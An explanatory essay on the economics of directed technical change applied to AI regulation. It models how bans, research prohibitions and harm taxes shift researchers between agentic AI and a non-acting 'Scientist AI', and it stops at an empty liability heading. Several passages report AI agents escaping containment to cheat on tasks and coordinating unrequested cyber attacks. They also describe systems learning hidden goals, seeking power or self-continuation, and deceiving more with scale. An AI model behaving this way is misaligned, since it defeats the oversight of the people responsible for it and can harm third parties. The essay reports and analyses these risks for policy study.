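# How regulation changes the allocation of researchers across competing AI approaches

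## Why the choice of research direction matters for AI regulation

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) using several technically distinct approaches, each of which improves only if researchers work on it. Few people have the skills for that work, so more effort on one approach leaves less for the others. Regulation changes what researchers stand to gain from working on each approach. A rule that makes an approach illegal to use, or expensive to sell, lowers the reward for improving it, and some of the researchers working on it may switch to something else. Economists study such shifts in the field of directed technical change, which explains why researchers choose to improve some technologies rather than others.

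### Rate and direction

Economists distinguish the rate of innovation, meaning how much research a society does, from its direction, meaning what the research is on. Markets left alone can get both wrong. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the standard reasons why firms do too little research: early inventors don't collect the profit from the later breakthroughs they make possible, and they pay fixed costs that imitators avoid. Firms may also choose the wrong direction, either by racing to sell something harmful or shoddy because it is profitable, or by crowding into one fashionable line of work. A regulator therefore wants more research overall but less of certain kinds, and it usually has to act before anyone knows which kinds will turn out to be harmful.

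In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Joshua Gans (2024) discusses the chemist Thomas Midgley, who invented both freon for refrigerators and anti-knock petrol. Governments eventually concluded that the damage to the ozone layer and the lead pollution outweighed the benefits, and they forced a shift to substitutes that cost more at the time. The regulation also made the substitutes more viable and drew scientists to them, so measuring only how much freon and lead it removed would miss part of its effect. In contrast, petrol cars beat electric cars in the early twentieth century, and a significant switch back has begun only recently, although people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more.

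Nuclear power shows how such a lead can arise. A reactor needs a substance that slows neutrons to the speed at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Light-water reactors use ordinary water, and heavy-water reactors use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When a civilian market opened, light water had a long head start, and it held the market before other designs were ready. Gans, drawing on Cowan, credits heavy water with lower running costs at first and probably better safety, and Canada stayed with it. Cowan's operating figures also favour heavy water, though they do not control for differences in regulation between countries, and the gap is much smaller when national averages are compared. Nobody in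 the 1950s could have ranked the designs with confidence. Theodore Stern's summary of cost studies from 1954, which Cowan cites, put a light-water design at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour and a sodium-graphite design at 10.3, but Stern warned that even this difference might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Regulation then reduced the options. By 1962, as Bryan and Teodoridis recount, the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency in charge of nuclear power, accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The trade journal NEI Magazine also attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology.

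The Navy was choosing an engine for submarines. Its choice shaped civilian electricity because research followed it.

### AI approaches whose relative safety is in dispute

The leading AI companies now concentrate on agents, systems that plan, act and pursue goals on their own across a wide range of tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the more dangerous way to build AI and proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their outputs, and neither would act in the world. Scientists could use such a system directly in their research. Developers could also use it as a guardrail on an agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed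 action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

The safety argument for AI systems that only estimate probabilities starts from the problems with giving a system goals. People cannot specify a goal precisely enough to exclude everything they would object to, and a system that optimises hard will tend to find the gaps. Even if the goal is well written, the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour later. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gains power, so a system with a harmless final goal can develop dangerous intermediate ones. On this view, a system that only estimates probabilities would avoid these problems because it would have no goal. Bengio and colleagues add that their proposed training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power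 should bring the system closer to that solution and make it both safer and more accurate.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build such systems, published a more formal version of the case in 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) centres on "consequence invariance", which means that training rewards the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claims that under stated conditions this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers and nothing in the training pushes towards it. This is a mathematical argument about a design, and it applies only where those conditions hold. A useful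 system also has to run searches and use tools. LawZero gives that work to separate, auditable code with a guardrail, so safety also depends partly on that code and its guardrail.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, holds that today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai încrezător* (2026). If he is right, the safety gap between the approaches is small, and a policy that moves researchers from agents to Scientist AI gives up useful progress for little added safety. That report dates from January 2026, before the incidents that Bengio discussed in September in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. The incidents make it hard to call agents harmless,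 but they don't establish whether such behaviour could become catastrophic. They are also not direct evidence of how a Scientist AI would behave at the same scale. Agents' faults are visible partly because people use agents widely, whereas the case for Scientist AI still rests mostly on its design.

Model size is a second point of dispute. Bryan and Teodoridis see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with what users intend, and they warn that a rule limiting size could block the technology that would make AI controllable. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems became more prone to misalignment and deception when developers trained them with more computing power. These claims can both be true, because complexity is not quite the same as training computation, and a larger model might follow everyday instructions better while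 also deceiving more capably in the rare cases where it deceives. But they support opposite decisions about whether to cap model size, and both rest on evidence from 2024 or earlier, which is old for this field.

A milder disagreement concerns whether to favor narrow systems, whose knowledge is limited to one domain, over general ones. Bengio and colleagues list narrowness among the ways to reduce risk, along with limits on what a system may do and how far ahead it may plan. Bryan and Teodoridis see a benefit in not restricting general models, because firms competing to build better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product, even if none of them is working on safety. If they are right, a restriction could remove the commercial pressure that would have made AI more controllable.

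### Who does the work

In the first of these disputes, agents are the leading approach, already advanced and in use, and Scientist AI is the lagging one. LawZero opened with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, in an AI industry worth roughly $1 trillion, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio explains the imbalance by saying that most leading laboratories keep pursuing agents because of immediate profit and lower costs, as reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

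Money has since become less of an obstacle. Bengio (2026) wrote in October that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asks researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI to leave if they put safety first. He told them that LawZero and groups like it lack time and people. Governments can find $200 million in a budget round, but it probably takes much longer to produce researchers who can use it well.

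When economists assume a limited pool of researchers, they mean that the number of people able to advance any approach is roughly fixed over the period that matters, so a gain for one approach is a loss for another. Researcher allocation is the share of that pool working on each approach. In Gans's model, the pool is strictly fixed in size and every scientist can change approach freely. Real researchers face a switching cost, which is whatever they lose in time, skill, output or pay by changing direction. Bryan and Teodoridis note that academic scientists also consider journals, reputation and the chance of a grant when choosing projects. A rule can therefore redirect research without changing anyone's salary.

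### What a regulator can do

The usual reason to regulate a technology is external harm, meaning damage from its use to people other than its makers and users. Lead from petrol exhaust, for example, harmed people who had never bought a car. Without regulation, firms have little commercial reason to consider this damage, and neither do researchers whose income depends on those firms' sales.

- An adoption ban forbids anyone to use an approach. Research on it stays legal.
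- A research prohibition forbids work that would advance an approach. People may go on using the version that already exists.
- A harm tax charges for the use of an approach an amount equal to its known external harm. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax.
- Ex post liability obliges the makers or users of a technology to pay for harm after it has occurred. In practice they cannot pay without limit; Gans caps the payment at the value gained from the technology, an assumption called limited liability.
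- A subsidy pays people to develop or use an approach. The Canadian and German money for LawZero is an example.

Liability can redirect research years before a court orders anyone to pay, because a researcher who expects the payment will take it into account when choosing what to work on. The harm tax and the bans apply before liability payments do, and they depend on what the regulator knows at that point. The regulator may know very little about a lagging approach that hardly anyone has used.

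An analysis of any of these instruments has to assume either fixed or endogenous allocation of researchers. Under fixed allocation, researchers stay where they are when the policy arrives. Under endogenous allocation, they can move when the policy changes their rewards. The first assumption is simpler and often reasonable over a few months. Take an adoption ban on agents. If researchers stay put, the analyst only has to compare the harm that the ban prevents with the benefits that it destroys. If they can move, the analyst also has to count the effects of where they go. They may go to Scientist AI and improve it, in which case the loss of benefits is smaller than it first seemed, because a better substitute becomes available. Or they may go to an approach whose faults nobody has discovered yet.

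Bryan and Teodoridis are worried about the second possibility. They point out that a regulator cannot know the benefits and harms of the directions that scientists would take up after a ban. They also describe a case in which liability for a visibly harmful approach drives firms to another that is less promising and still potentially dangerous. An assessment that ignores how a rule moves researchers may therefore be wrong in either direction, so a regulator cannot correct for the error by being slightly more or less cautious.

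## Where researchers go without regulation, and where society would want them

To judge how a rule redirects research, we need to know where researchers would go without regulation and where they would do the most good. Gans (2025, *Journal of Public Economics*) derives both in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The set-up

Gans models an economy with many sectors, placed on a scale from 0, where approach A suits best, to 1, where approach B does. If Q_A and Q_B are the qualities of the two approaches, a firm in the sector at position i produces (1 − i)Q_A with A, or iQ_B with B, so a firm near either end gets almost nothing from the approach that doesn't suit it. Each firm uses one approach at a time and can switch between periods at no cost.

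Approaches A and B both start at quality zero, and research raises their quality in steps of size Δ. In each of two periods, a share s of the researchers works on A and the rest, 1 − s, work on B. A gains a step with probability h(s), and B with probability h(1 − s). The function h rises with the number of researchers, but each additional researcher adds less. For example, if h(s) = √s, a quarter of the researchers gives an approach an even chance of advancing, and all of them make an advance certain. An approach gains at most one step per period, so it finishes the second period at quality 0, Δ or 2Δ.

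Either approach may also cause external harm. The harm is 0 or δ, multiplied by how well the approach suits the sector, so a harmful A used in sector i has a net value of (1 − i)(Q_A − δ). Nobody knows beforehand whether either approach is harmful. Each is harmful with probability μ, independently of the other, and Gans assumes μ is at most one half.

He also assumes that Δ ≤ δ ≤ 2Δ, and much of what follows depends on this assumption. It means that a harmful approach does at least as much harm as good after advancing one step, and at least as much good as harm after advancing two.

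People learn about harm only by using an approach. If harm shows up, they know for certain that the approach is harmful. If it doesn't, they become more confident that the approach is safe, and the more sectors have tried it, the more confident they become. With I for the share of sectors that used the approach without incident, the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)].

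If μ = 0.4, for example, the probability of harm falls to 0.25 after uneventful use in half the sectors and to zero after uneventful use in every sector. It stays at 0.4 for an approach that nobody has used.

In each period, research comes first, then firms choose which approach to use, and then people may discover any harm. The interesting decisions come at the start of the second period, when one approach may be ahead and people may know something about its harm.

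### Why most researchers join the leading approach

Researchers who advance an approach own the new version for one period, sell it to firms and share the proceeds equally. The previous version is free to everyone, so researchers can charge a firm only for what the new version adds over the firm's best alternative. These prices don't include external harm.

In the first period, neither approach exists yet and both offer the same prospects, so researchers split evenly. Suppose A then advances and B does not. The possible earnings in the second period are as follows.

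| Which approach advances | Earnings of A's researchers | Earnings of B's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Δ/2 | 0 |
| Both | 5Δ/12 | Δ/6 |
| Only B | 0 | Δ/4 |

If only A advances, every firm buys the new version. Firms can still use the old A for free, so a firm at position i pays (1 − i)Δ for the improvement, and A's researchers earn Δ/2 across all sectors. If only B advances, it reaches the quality A already had. Firms above one half prefer B, but A is free, so they pay only the difference, (2i − 1)Δ, and B's researchers earn Δ/4. If both advance, A has twice B's quality, so B sells only to the third of firms that suit it best, and its researchers earn Δ/6. A's researchers lose those customers and some pricing power, but still earn 5Δ/12.

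Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities and dividing by the number of people who share them gives the expected reward per researcher:

- on A: [h(s)/s] × ½ × [1 − h(1 − s)/6] × Δ
- on B: [h(1 − s)/(1 − s)] × ¼ × [1 − h(s)/3] × Δ

Researchers move between A and B until the expected rewards are equal, since otherwise somebody could earn more by switching. With h(s) = √s and an even split, a researcher on A would expect about 0.62Δ and one on B about 0.27Δ. People therefore leave B for A, which lowers the reward for each researcher on A and raises it for those who stay on B. The rewards are equal, at about 0.50Δ, when 88.3 percent of researchers work on A.

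Gans doesn't choose a specific h, so he reports only that more than half of researchers will join the leader. The 88 percent comes from using the square root for h in his condition. This share doesn't depend much on how hard research is. It would be about 84 percent if every success probability were half as large, and it approaches 80 percent as success becomes very unlikely. A differently shaped h would change it more.

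Most researchers join A even though Gans sets their switching costs to zero, lets firms change approach freely and gives nobody a lasting patent on the leading approach. They do so because an advance on A sells to a large market whatever happens to B, while an advance on B can at best bring B level with A.

If both approaches were harmless and h were the square root, a planner maximising total output would also put 88 percent of researchers on the leading approach. An improvement to that approach helps more firms, so working on it pays more and attracts more researchers. So a heavy concentration of researchers on one approach to AI, such as agents, doesn't by itself show that the market has allocated them badly.

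### How markets misdirect research even without harm

The market and the planner agree partly by coincidence, because of the square root. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show why. A researcher chooses a problem by its average reward, the total prize divided by the number of people pursuing it, but society gains only the researcher's marginal contribution, the extra chance of success they add.

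Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Solving one problem is worth 160 and solving the other is worth 100, and each researcher who tries a problem has an independent one-half chance of solving it. If they split up, the expected total is 80 + 50 = 130. If both take the more valuable problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is three quarters, and the expected total is 120. They should split up, but both will choose the more valuable problem, because each expects 60 from sharing it and only 50 from working alone on the other. Only 40 of that 60 is new value. The other 20 is a loss to the colleague, who would have expected 80 from working on the problem alone.

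With many researchers, the market's allocation matches the planner's only when a 1 percent increase in the number working on a problem always raises the chance of success by the same percentage, however many already work on it. If the chance of success grows with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, that percentage is always half a percent. If the percentage falls as more researchers join, which seems the more natural assumption, too many work on the "hot" problem. It has to fall eventually, because no probability can exceed one.

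The same thing happens in Gans's model, and he proves that it pushes too many researchers towards the leader. The effect on allocation can be large, for example when h(s) = 2s − s², which flattens out completely by the time everyone has joined. If A is one step ahead and neither approach causes harm, every researcher works on A, whereas a planner would keep about 27 percent on B. The misallocation lowers expected output by only about 4 percent.

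Crowding also arises because researchers and a planner weigh the future differently. An unsolved problem is still there next year, so a planner has less reason to put everyone on the best one at once. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with problems worth 3 and 1, where one researcher has a 3/8 chance of success and two together have 1/2. Over a single period, putting both on the valuable problem does no harm. Over two periods, splitting them at first gives an expected total of 2.55, against 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. Both still choose the valuable problem, because each expects 1.25 by staying on it and about 0.90 by leaving. A researcher who leaves preserves value for the future but gets only half of it.

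Patents don't help here, since they reward people for solving a problem but don't stop others from crowding onto it. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly estimate the loss at up to about 20 percent of the value of research, though the estimate depends heavily on how the value of problems is distributed and is close to zero for some distributions. The estimate also leaves out the effects of timing, which they think may matter far more.

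Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, studies research that will be useful only later. His example is again petrol cars, which carmakers kept improving although many people expected a large market for alternatives. In the two-period version of his model, a scientist divides her time between a technology in use now and one that may replace it in the second period. She can sell an improvement to the current technology at once, but she can sell an improvement to the future one only if the switch happens and no one has produced a better version by then. Anyone who produces a better version builds on her work without having to pay her.

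Suppose that the switch has an even chance of happening, that each improvement adds 50 percent to quality, and that successors overtake the researcher with probability 0.8. With a square-root success curve, Acemoglu's formulas imply that she will spend less than 1 percent of her time on the future technology, while a planner would have her spend about 14.5 percent. If successors never overtook her, both figures would be 10 percent. The prospect of successors makes her early work less valuable to her but more valuable to society, which benefits from what they build on it.

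In Acemoglu's fuller model, with many scientists and no fixed end, it can be an equilibrium for nobody to work on the replacement. He notes that making later inventors pay earlier ones would solve the problem in principle, but every later steam engine would then have earned royalties for Newcomen and Watt. Diversity among researchers is a partial remedy, because some will have skills that suit the neglected technology, expect its time to come sooner than others do, or care little about profit. Bengio's appeal to researchers who put safety first relies on people of this kind.

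Racing is another cause of misdirection. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that firms hurry towards easy but less valuable inventions, and that they take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the social value. The easy inventions may belong to a lagging approach, in which case racing might draw too many researchers to it.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, explain the incentive with an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half as much, because the first has already dealt with part of the disease. Finding the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and finding the treatment first gives 6 + 5 = 11. If the treatment is twice as quick to find, value multiplied by speed is 12 for the treatment and 10 for the vaccine. A firm with many rivals works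 on the treatment, because it can expect only a small share of whatever comes afterwards and so cares mostly about being first to something. A planner with the same number of firms would care less about speed, because so many researchers would find either one quickly.

Higher rewards can make this worse. They attract more firms, which gives each firm a stronger reason to choose the quick project, so more research gets done but its allocation across projects gets worse. Bryan and colleagues tested the idea on drug companies in the first half of 2020, before large public subsidies for Covid-19 vaccines began. They estimate that a planner would have had 74 percent more firms working on vaccines. Most of that gap comes from firms earning less than a vaccine's social value, rather than from racing. If firms had earned the full value, a gap of 10.2 percent would have remained. The estimate comes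 from one industry in an emergency and depends on a model of what firms would otherwise have done.

None of this implies that there is too much research overall. *Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021) reviews estimates that account for racing and for inventions that merely take customers from a rival, and still finds research is worth much more to society than to the firms that pay for it. One study it cites estimates that the social return is at least twice the private return. The evidence about the direction of research is weaker. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), a lecture, combines findings from several fields with rough estimates of external harms and price markups, and describes the resulting evidence of distortion as suggestive.

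Correcting the direction of research is harder than increasing the amount, because a regulator has to judge the value of inventions that nobody made. Patents and prizes reward only existing inventions. Bryan and Lemus conclude that such policies can produce the right amount of research but in the wrong direction. In an earlier abstract of their paper, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they went further and wrote that these policies may do worse than no policy at all.

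### Where a planner would send researchers

The social optimum is the combination of research and use that maximises total benefit minus total harm. Economists often describe it as the choice of an imaginary planner. In Gans's model, the planner decides both where researchers work and which approach each firm uses. She knows no more about harm than anyone else, but unlike market participants, she takes it into account.

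This makes no difference in the first period. Using an approach that has advanced one step brings a benefit of Δ and an expected harm of μδ. Since μ is at most one half and δ at most 2Δ, the expected harm never exceeds the benefit, so the planner is willing to let firms use whatever researchers produce. She also splits researchers evenly, as the market does. Gans adds that even if μ were somewhat higher and first use did more expected harm than good, it could still be worthwhile, because using an approach is the only way to find out whether it is safe.

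Unregulated firms and the planner make different choices in the second period. The planner permits an approach only where its quality exceeds its expected harm, and she divides the sectors between A and B according to the difference. Unregulated firms consider only quality, so they keep using a harmful approach at quality Δ even though this makes society worse off on balance.

The planner's choice of research depends on what people learned in the first period. If A alone advanced, every firm used it, so everyone now knows whether it is harmful. If it is safe, the planner puts more than half the researchers on A, as the market does, but still keeps some on B for the firms that A suits badly.

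Suppose instead that both approaches advanced, half the firms used each, and only A was found to cause harm. (This is Gans's Proposition 1, with the letters swapped.) In the market, researchers still divide evenly, because nobody there takes harm into account. The planner assigns more than half of them to B, but not all. Although B is already in use, the firms best suited to A get very little from it, and they would gain a good deal from A if it advanced far enough to be worth its harm.

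Gans's planner may leave hardly anyone on A. If δ = 1.5Δ and μ = 1/3, so that B's clean record has brought its probability of harm down to 0.2, the best allocation under the square-root curve puts only about 1 percent of researchers on A. If harm is nearer the bottom of Gans's range, at δ = 1.1Δ, and μ = 1/2, the share is about 11 percent. So when a tried and apparently safe alternative exists, the planner mostly moves researchers away from harm, as one would expect.

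### Doubling down on a harmful approach

Matters are different when the alternative is untried. Suppose that only A advanced and that use has shown it to be harmful. B is still at quality zero, and the probability that it is harmful is still μ. Most people's first thought would be to send researchers to B. But Gans shows, in his Proposition 2, that the planner wants more than half of them on A whenever

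μ > (δ − Δ)/δ.

He calls this "doubling down", which means putting more research into an approach known to be harmful so that its benefits come to outweigh its harm.

The condition comes from comparing what an advance is worth on each side. At its present quality A does more harm than good, so the planner won't allow anyone to use it. One more step would take its quality to 2Δ and its net value to 2Δ − δ. One step on B would give it a net value of Δ − μδ, allowing for the chance that it turns out to be harmful as well. Call these two values a and b. If A advances, society gains a/2, because the average sector's suitability is one half. If B advances, it gains b/2. If both advance they partly duplicate each other, since each firm can use only one. Gans's expression for expected welfare then simplifies to

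½ × [h(s)a + h(1 − s)b − h(s)h(1 − s) × ab/(a + b)].

The last term represents duplication. When researchers are split evenly, it affects both approaches equally, so the better direction to move them depends only on whether a or b is larger. Moving them towards A is better if 2Δ − δ > Δ − μδ, which rearranges to Gans's condition.

Suppose δ = 1.5Δ. The next step on A raises its net value from −0.5Δ to +0.5Δ. Since the planner leaves A unused at −0.5Δ, the step is worth 0.5Δ. The first step on B is worth Δ − 1.5μΔ, which is also 0.5Δ if μ is one third. If μ is higher, the first step on B is worth less than the next step on A. The table shows the best allocation for several values of μ, calculated from the welfare expression with h(s) = √s.

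| Probability that B is harmful | Net value of A after its next step | Net value of B after its first step | Planner's share of researchers on A | Unregulated share on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50Δ | 0.70Δ | 13% | 88% |
| 0.33 | 0.50Δ | 0.50Δ | 50% | 88% |
| 0.40 | 0.50Δ | 0.40Δ | 80% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.50Δ | 0.25Δ | 97% | 88% |

In the top row, the market allocates researchers badly, and a regulator should want most of them to move. In the bottom row, the error is smaller and in the opposite direction, with too few people working on A, the approach everyone knows to be harmful. The market still does not do nearly as well as the planner there, because she forbids the use of A unless it advances, while unregulated firms would keep using it either way.

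The optimum is also sensitive to μ. Raising μ from 0.33 to 0.40 moves 30 percent of all researchers from B to A. Because the two approaches are substitutes, having both adds limited value once one becomes the better bet. The right policy may depend on estimating the probability of harm from an almost unused technology to within seven percentage points, and I doubt that any regulator could do that.

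The threshold rises with the harm A does, so a more harmful A strengthens the case for trying B instead of improving A. When δ is 1.1Δ, doubling down on A is right if B has more than a 9 percent chance of being harmful, because one more step would bring A's benefits well above its harm. When δ is 1.8Δ, the threshold is 44 percent.

In the dispute over agents, where society would want researchers therefore depends largely on how likely Scientist AI is to be harmful. Someone persuaded by LawZero's mathematical argument would choose a low μ and want most researchers to move. Someone who thinks that only wide use reveals a system's faults might choose a μ close to one half, and could then favour more work on agents even while agreeing with the first person that agents are harmful today and about every incident so far.

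### What doubling down rests on

The argument for doubling down works only if an advanced A is worth using despite its harm. If δ exceeds 2Δ, the harm outweighs even two steps of progress.

It also needs the harm to stay the same as A improves. In Gans's main model, a harmful A does as much damage at quality 2Δ as at quality Δ, so progress adds only benefit. He briefly considers the alternative, in which harm grows in proportion to quality. An approach is then worth using either at every quality or at none, so research can't turn a bad approach into a good one. This alternative seems at least as plausible for AI. An agent that escapes containment can do more damage if it is more capable, and the experiments on deception that Bengio and colleagues cite also suggest that harm grows with capability.

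The next step on A must also be large enough. Gans's condition is equivalent to Δ > (1 − μ)δ, where Δ here is the improvement that further research on A would bring. Gans assumes that a second step on A is as large as a first step on B. If researchers have already made the easiest improvements to A, the next step will be smaller, and doubling down will be right in fewer cases.

When researchers double down on A, they make it so useful that its benefits outweigh the harm, but the harm continues. This differs from safety research, because nothing researchers do in this model reduces δ. The planner counts the outcome as an improvement whether or not anyone compensates the people harmed. Making A less harmful would be a separate reason to work on it, but Gans doesn't include it.

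Finally, the planner's calculation ends with the second period, so it leaves out two possible benefits of B. If B advances and firms use it, they learn whether it is harmful, but no decisions remain for that knowledge to improve. B's first step also has no value as a foundation for later ones, which is the kind of value that Acemoglu's scientist neglects. A longer horizon would add both benefits to the case for B. Their size depends on how long society expects to keep choosing between the two approaches, and on whether firms would give up A once B had proved safe.

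## What bans, taxes and liability do to researchers' choices

Suppose again that only A has advanced and it has proved harmful, while B is untried and harmful with probability μ. The AI industry is in roughly this position if one takes this year's incidents as proof that agents cause harm and regards Scientist AI as untested. Without regulation, about 88 percent of researchers would stay on A under the square-root curve.

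Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress* separates policies that make research more costly from policies that make its results less profitable. A ban on research acts on the research directly, while adoption bans, taxes and liability reduce the profits from its results. Policies of the second kind change what researchers choose to work on only because researchers can foresee what their results will be worth.

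### The benchmark: a tax on both approaches

In Gans's model, a regulator can reach the social optimum by taxing both approaches at their expected harm. The supplier of A to the firm at position i would pay (1 − i)δ, because A is known to be harmful. The supplier of B would pay iμδ, the harm B might do in that sector multiplied by the probability that B is harmful. The regulator sets both taxes before the second round of research and refunds nothing if B turns out to be safe.

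After tax, an improved A is worth a = 2Δ − δ in the sector that suits it best, and an improved B is worth b = Δ − μδ. These are the values that the planner compares. The old version of A is worth less than the tax on it, so nobody uses it. If a share s of researchers works on A, the expected reward per researcher is:

- on A: [h(s)/s] × ½a × [1 − h(1 − s) × b/(a + b)]
- on B: [h(1 − s)/(1 − s)] × ½b × [1 − h(s) × a/(a + b)]

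The last bracket in each line allows for competition if the other approach advances too.

The planner balances the same two expressions, except that it uses each researcher's marginal contribution to the chance of success instead of the average, h(s)/s. If h(s) = s^k, with k between 0 and 1, the marginal contribution is k times the average. The k cancels out, so researchers go where the planner would send them. This is Gans's Proposition 3, and the square root is the case k = ½. The regulator doesn't have to tell anyone what to work on, or even know how hard the research is. With other success curves, the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe would remain.

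### Why regulators may be unable to tax unproven harm

Gans thinks it may be impractical or politically hard to tax B before anyone has used it, so he compares instruments that regulators apply only after they have proof of harm. B's developers could fairly say that they have hurt no one, and the regulator would have no accident figures to rebut them. To set the tax, the regulator would also need an accurate μ, since a small error in it can lead a large share of researchers to choose the wrong approach.

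Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that taxes on harm don't achieve the best outcome. In their model, people disagree about the risks of an AI system, and the regulator can't observe what its developers expect. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs testing before release.

At the other extreme, a regulator could forbid an approach because it is untried. Gans considers this for the case where A has proved safe. Nobody would work on B if the regulator banned it, prohibited research on it, or taxed it as if its harm were certain. He thinks this might be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough or likely enough. However, it would also prevent anyone from finding out whether B was any good.

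### Adoption bans

An adoption ban removes all reward for improving A, so every researcher moves to B. It also raises the reward for improving B, because firms can no longer fall back on the free version of A. The firm at position i will now pay the full iΔ for B, and B's researchers earn Δ/2 instead of Δ/4 if they alone succeed. With the square-root curve, each researcher can expect to earn 0.50Δ, about as much as without regulation. Firms bear the cost of the ban, since they lose the free version of A and pay B's researchers everything that B is worth to them.

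If B doesn't advance, firms have nothing to use. The square root leaves out this risk, because it makes success certain when everyone works on one approach. If every success probability were half as large, B would fail half the time. If B advances, every firm uses it, and it may also prove harmful. The ban also rules out concentrating research on A, which may have been the better choice if B is likely to be harmful.

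Gans points out in a footnote that an adoption ban leaves research legal, so somebody might improve A anyway. An improved A would do more good than harm, and the regulator would be tempted to legalise it. Researchers who foresee this have a reason to keep working on A despite the ban.

That reason could be strong if the regulator legalises only the improved version and doesn't tax it. Firms couldn't fall back on the old version, so A's researchers could charge for two steps of progress instead of one. Under Gans's pricing rule, they would earn Δ if they alone succeeded, twice what they would earn without regulation, and about 97 percent of researchers would work on A. A ban that nobody expects to last could therefore send more researchers to the harmful approach than no ban. Gans excludes this problem by assuming that regulators keep their word.

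### Research prohibitions

A research prohibition also moves every researcher to B, but firms may go on using A in its present form. If B fails, all of them keep using A. If B advances, half switch to it, and the half better suited to A stay. At its present quality A does more harm than good, so each firm that uses it makes society worse off. An adoption ban leads to the same research without that harm, so Gans finds that a research prohibition is always worse than an adoption ban (Proposition 4). A research prohibition on agents would leave today's systems running and stop anyone from making them more useful.

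Outside the model, a research prohibition might leave fewer people working on B than an adoption ban would. Because the old A is still free under a research prohibition, B's researchers earn only Δ/4 if they succeed, half as much as under an adoption ban. Researchers in Gans's model have nowhere else to go, so the lower payoff makes no difference to them, but real researchers could leave for another field. On the other hand, no improved A appears under a research prohibition, so the regulator isn't tempted to relent.

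### A harm tax on the leading approach

Under a harm tax, firms pay (1 − i)δ to use A and nothing to use B, whose harm nobody has proved. They stop using the present version of A, as they would under an adoption ban, but may use an improved version if they pay the tax. A's researchers can therefore still earn (2Δ − δ)/2 if they alone succeed, or 0.25Δ when δ = 1.5Δ. B's researchers earn Δ/2 if they alone succeed, the same as under the ban.

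In the formulas for the benchmark, this amounts to a = 2Δ − δ and b = Δ. With the square root and δ = 1.5Δ, only about 3 percent of researchers stay on A, but they are worth having there because the first few researchers on an approach add the most. They have an 18 percent chance of advancing A, while their absence from B lowers its chance only from 100 to 98 percent.

In Gans's paper, the tax is never worse than the adoption ban (Proposition 5). The reason is easiest to see when the success curve has the form s^k. If B is certainly harmless, the tax charges the right amount for both approaches, so researchers are divided between them as the planner would choose, and no ban can improve on that. Any chance that B is harmful makes both policies look worse, but the ban loses more because it puts more researchers on B and leads more firms to use it.

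The tax allocates researchers as a planner would if she were certain that B was safe, however dangerous B may be. With δ = 1.5Δ and μ at one half, the planner would put 97 percent of researchers on A, but the tax puts only 3 percent there. Gans shows more generally (Proposition 6) that while B's harm is unknown, moving some researchers to A from the tax's allocation would raise expected welfare. The tax also leaves too few firms using A. When both approaches advance and μ is one third, a third of firms use A, although half of them should.

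The tax can even move researchers away from the best allocation. If δ = 1.1Δ and μ is one third, the planner wants 88 percent of researchers on A, about the same share as without regulation. The tax cuts that share to 33 percent. It still stops firms from using the harmful old version, so society might be better off with the tax.

Gans's remedy is to charge A less than its full harm, to make up for the fact that B pays nothing. In his Proposition 7, the regulator sets the tax after seeing the research results. If only A has advanced, the full tax is right. If both have advanced, the tax in the sector that suits A best should be

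δ × Δ(1 − 2μ)/(Δ − μδ),

and proportionately less elsewhere. Each firm then chooses as the planner would. With δ = 1.5Δ, this is two thirds of the full harm when μ is one third, and nothing at all when μ is one half. A regulator would have to explain in public why an approach with proven harm pays no tax.

Gans concludes that this adjusted tax also allocates researchers correctly, at least when h(s) = s^k. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow when B starts from nothing. If only B advances, its researchers still earn Δ/2, with no deduction for the harm B may do. With δ = 1.5Δ and μ = 1/2, the adjusted tax would put about 70 percent of researchers on A, which is much better than 3 percent but still short of 97 percent.

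### Ex post liability

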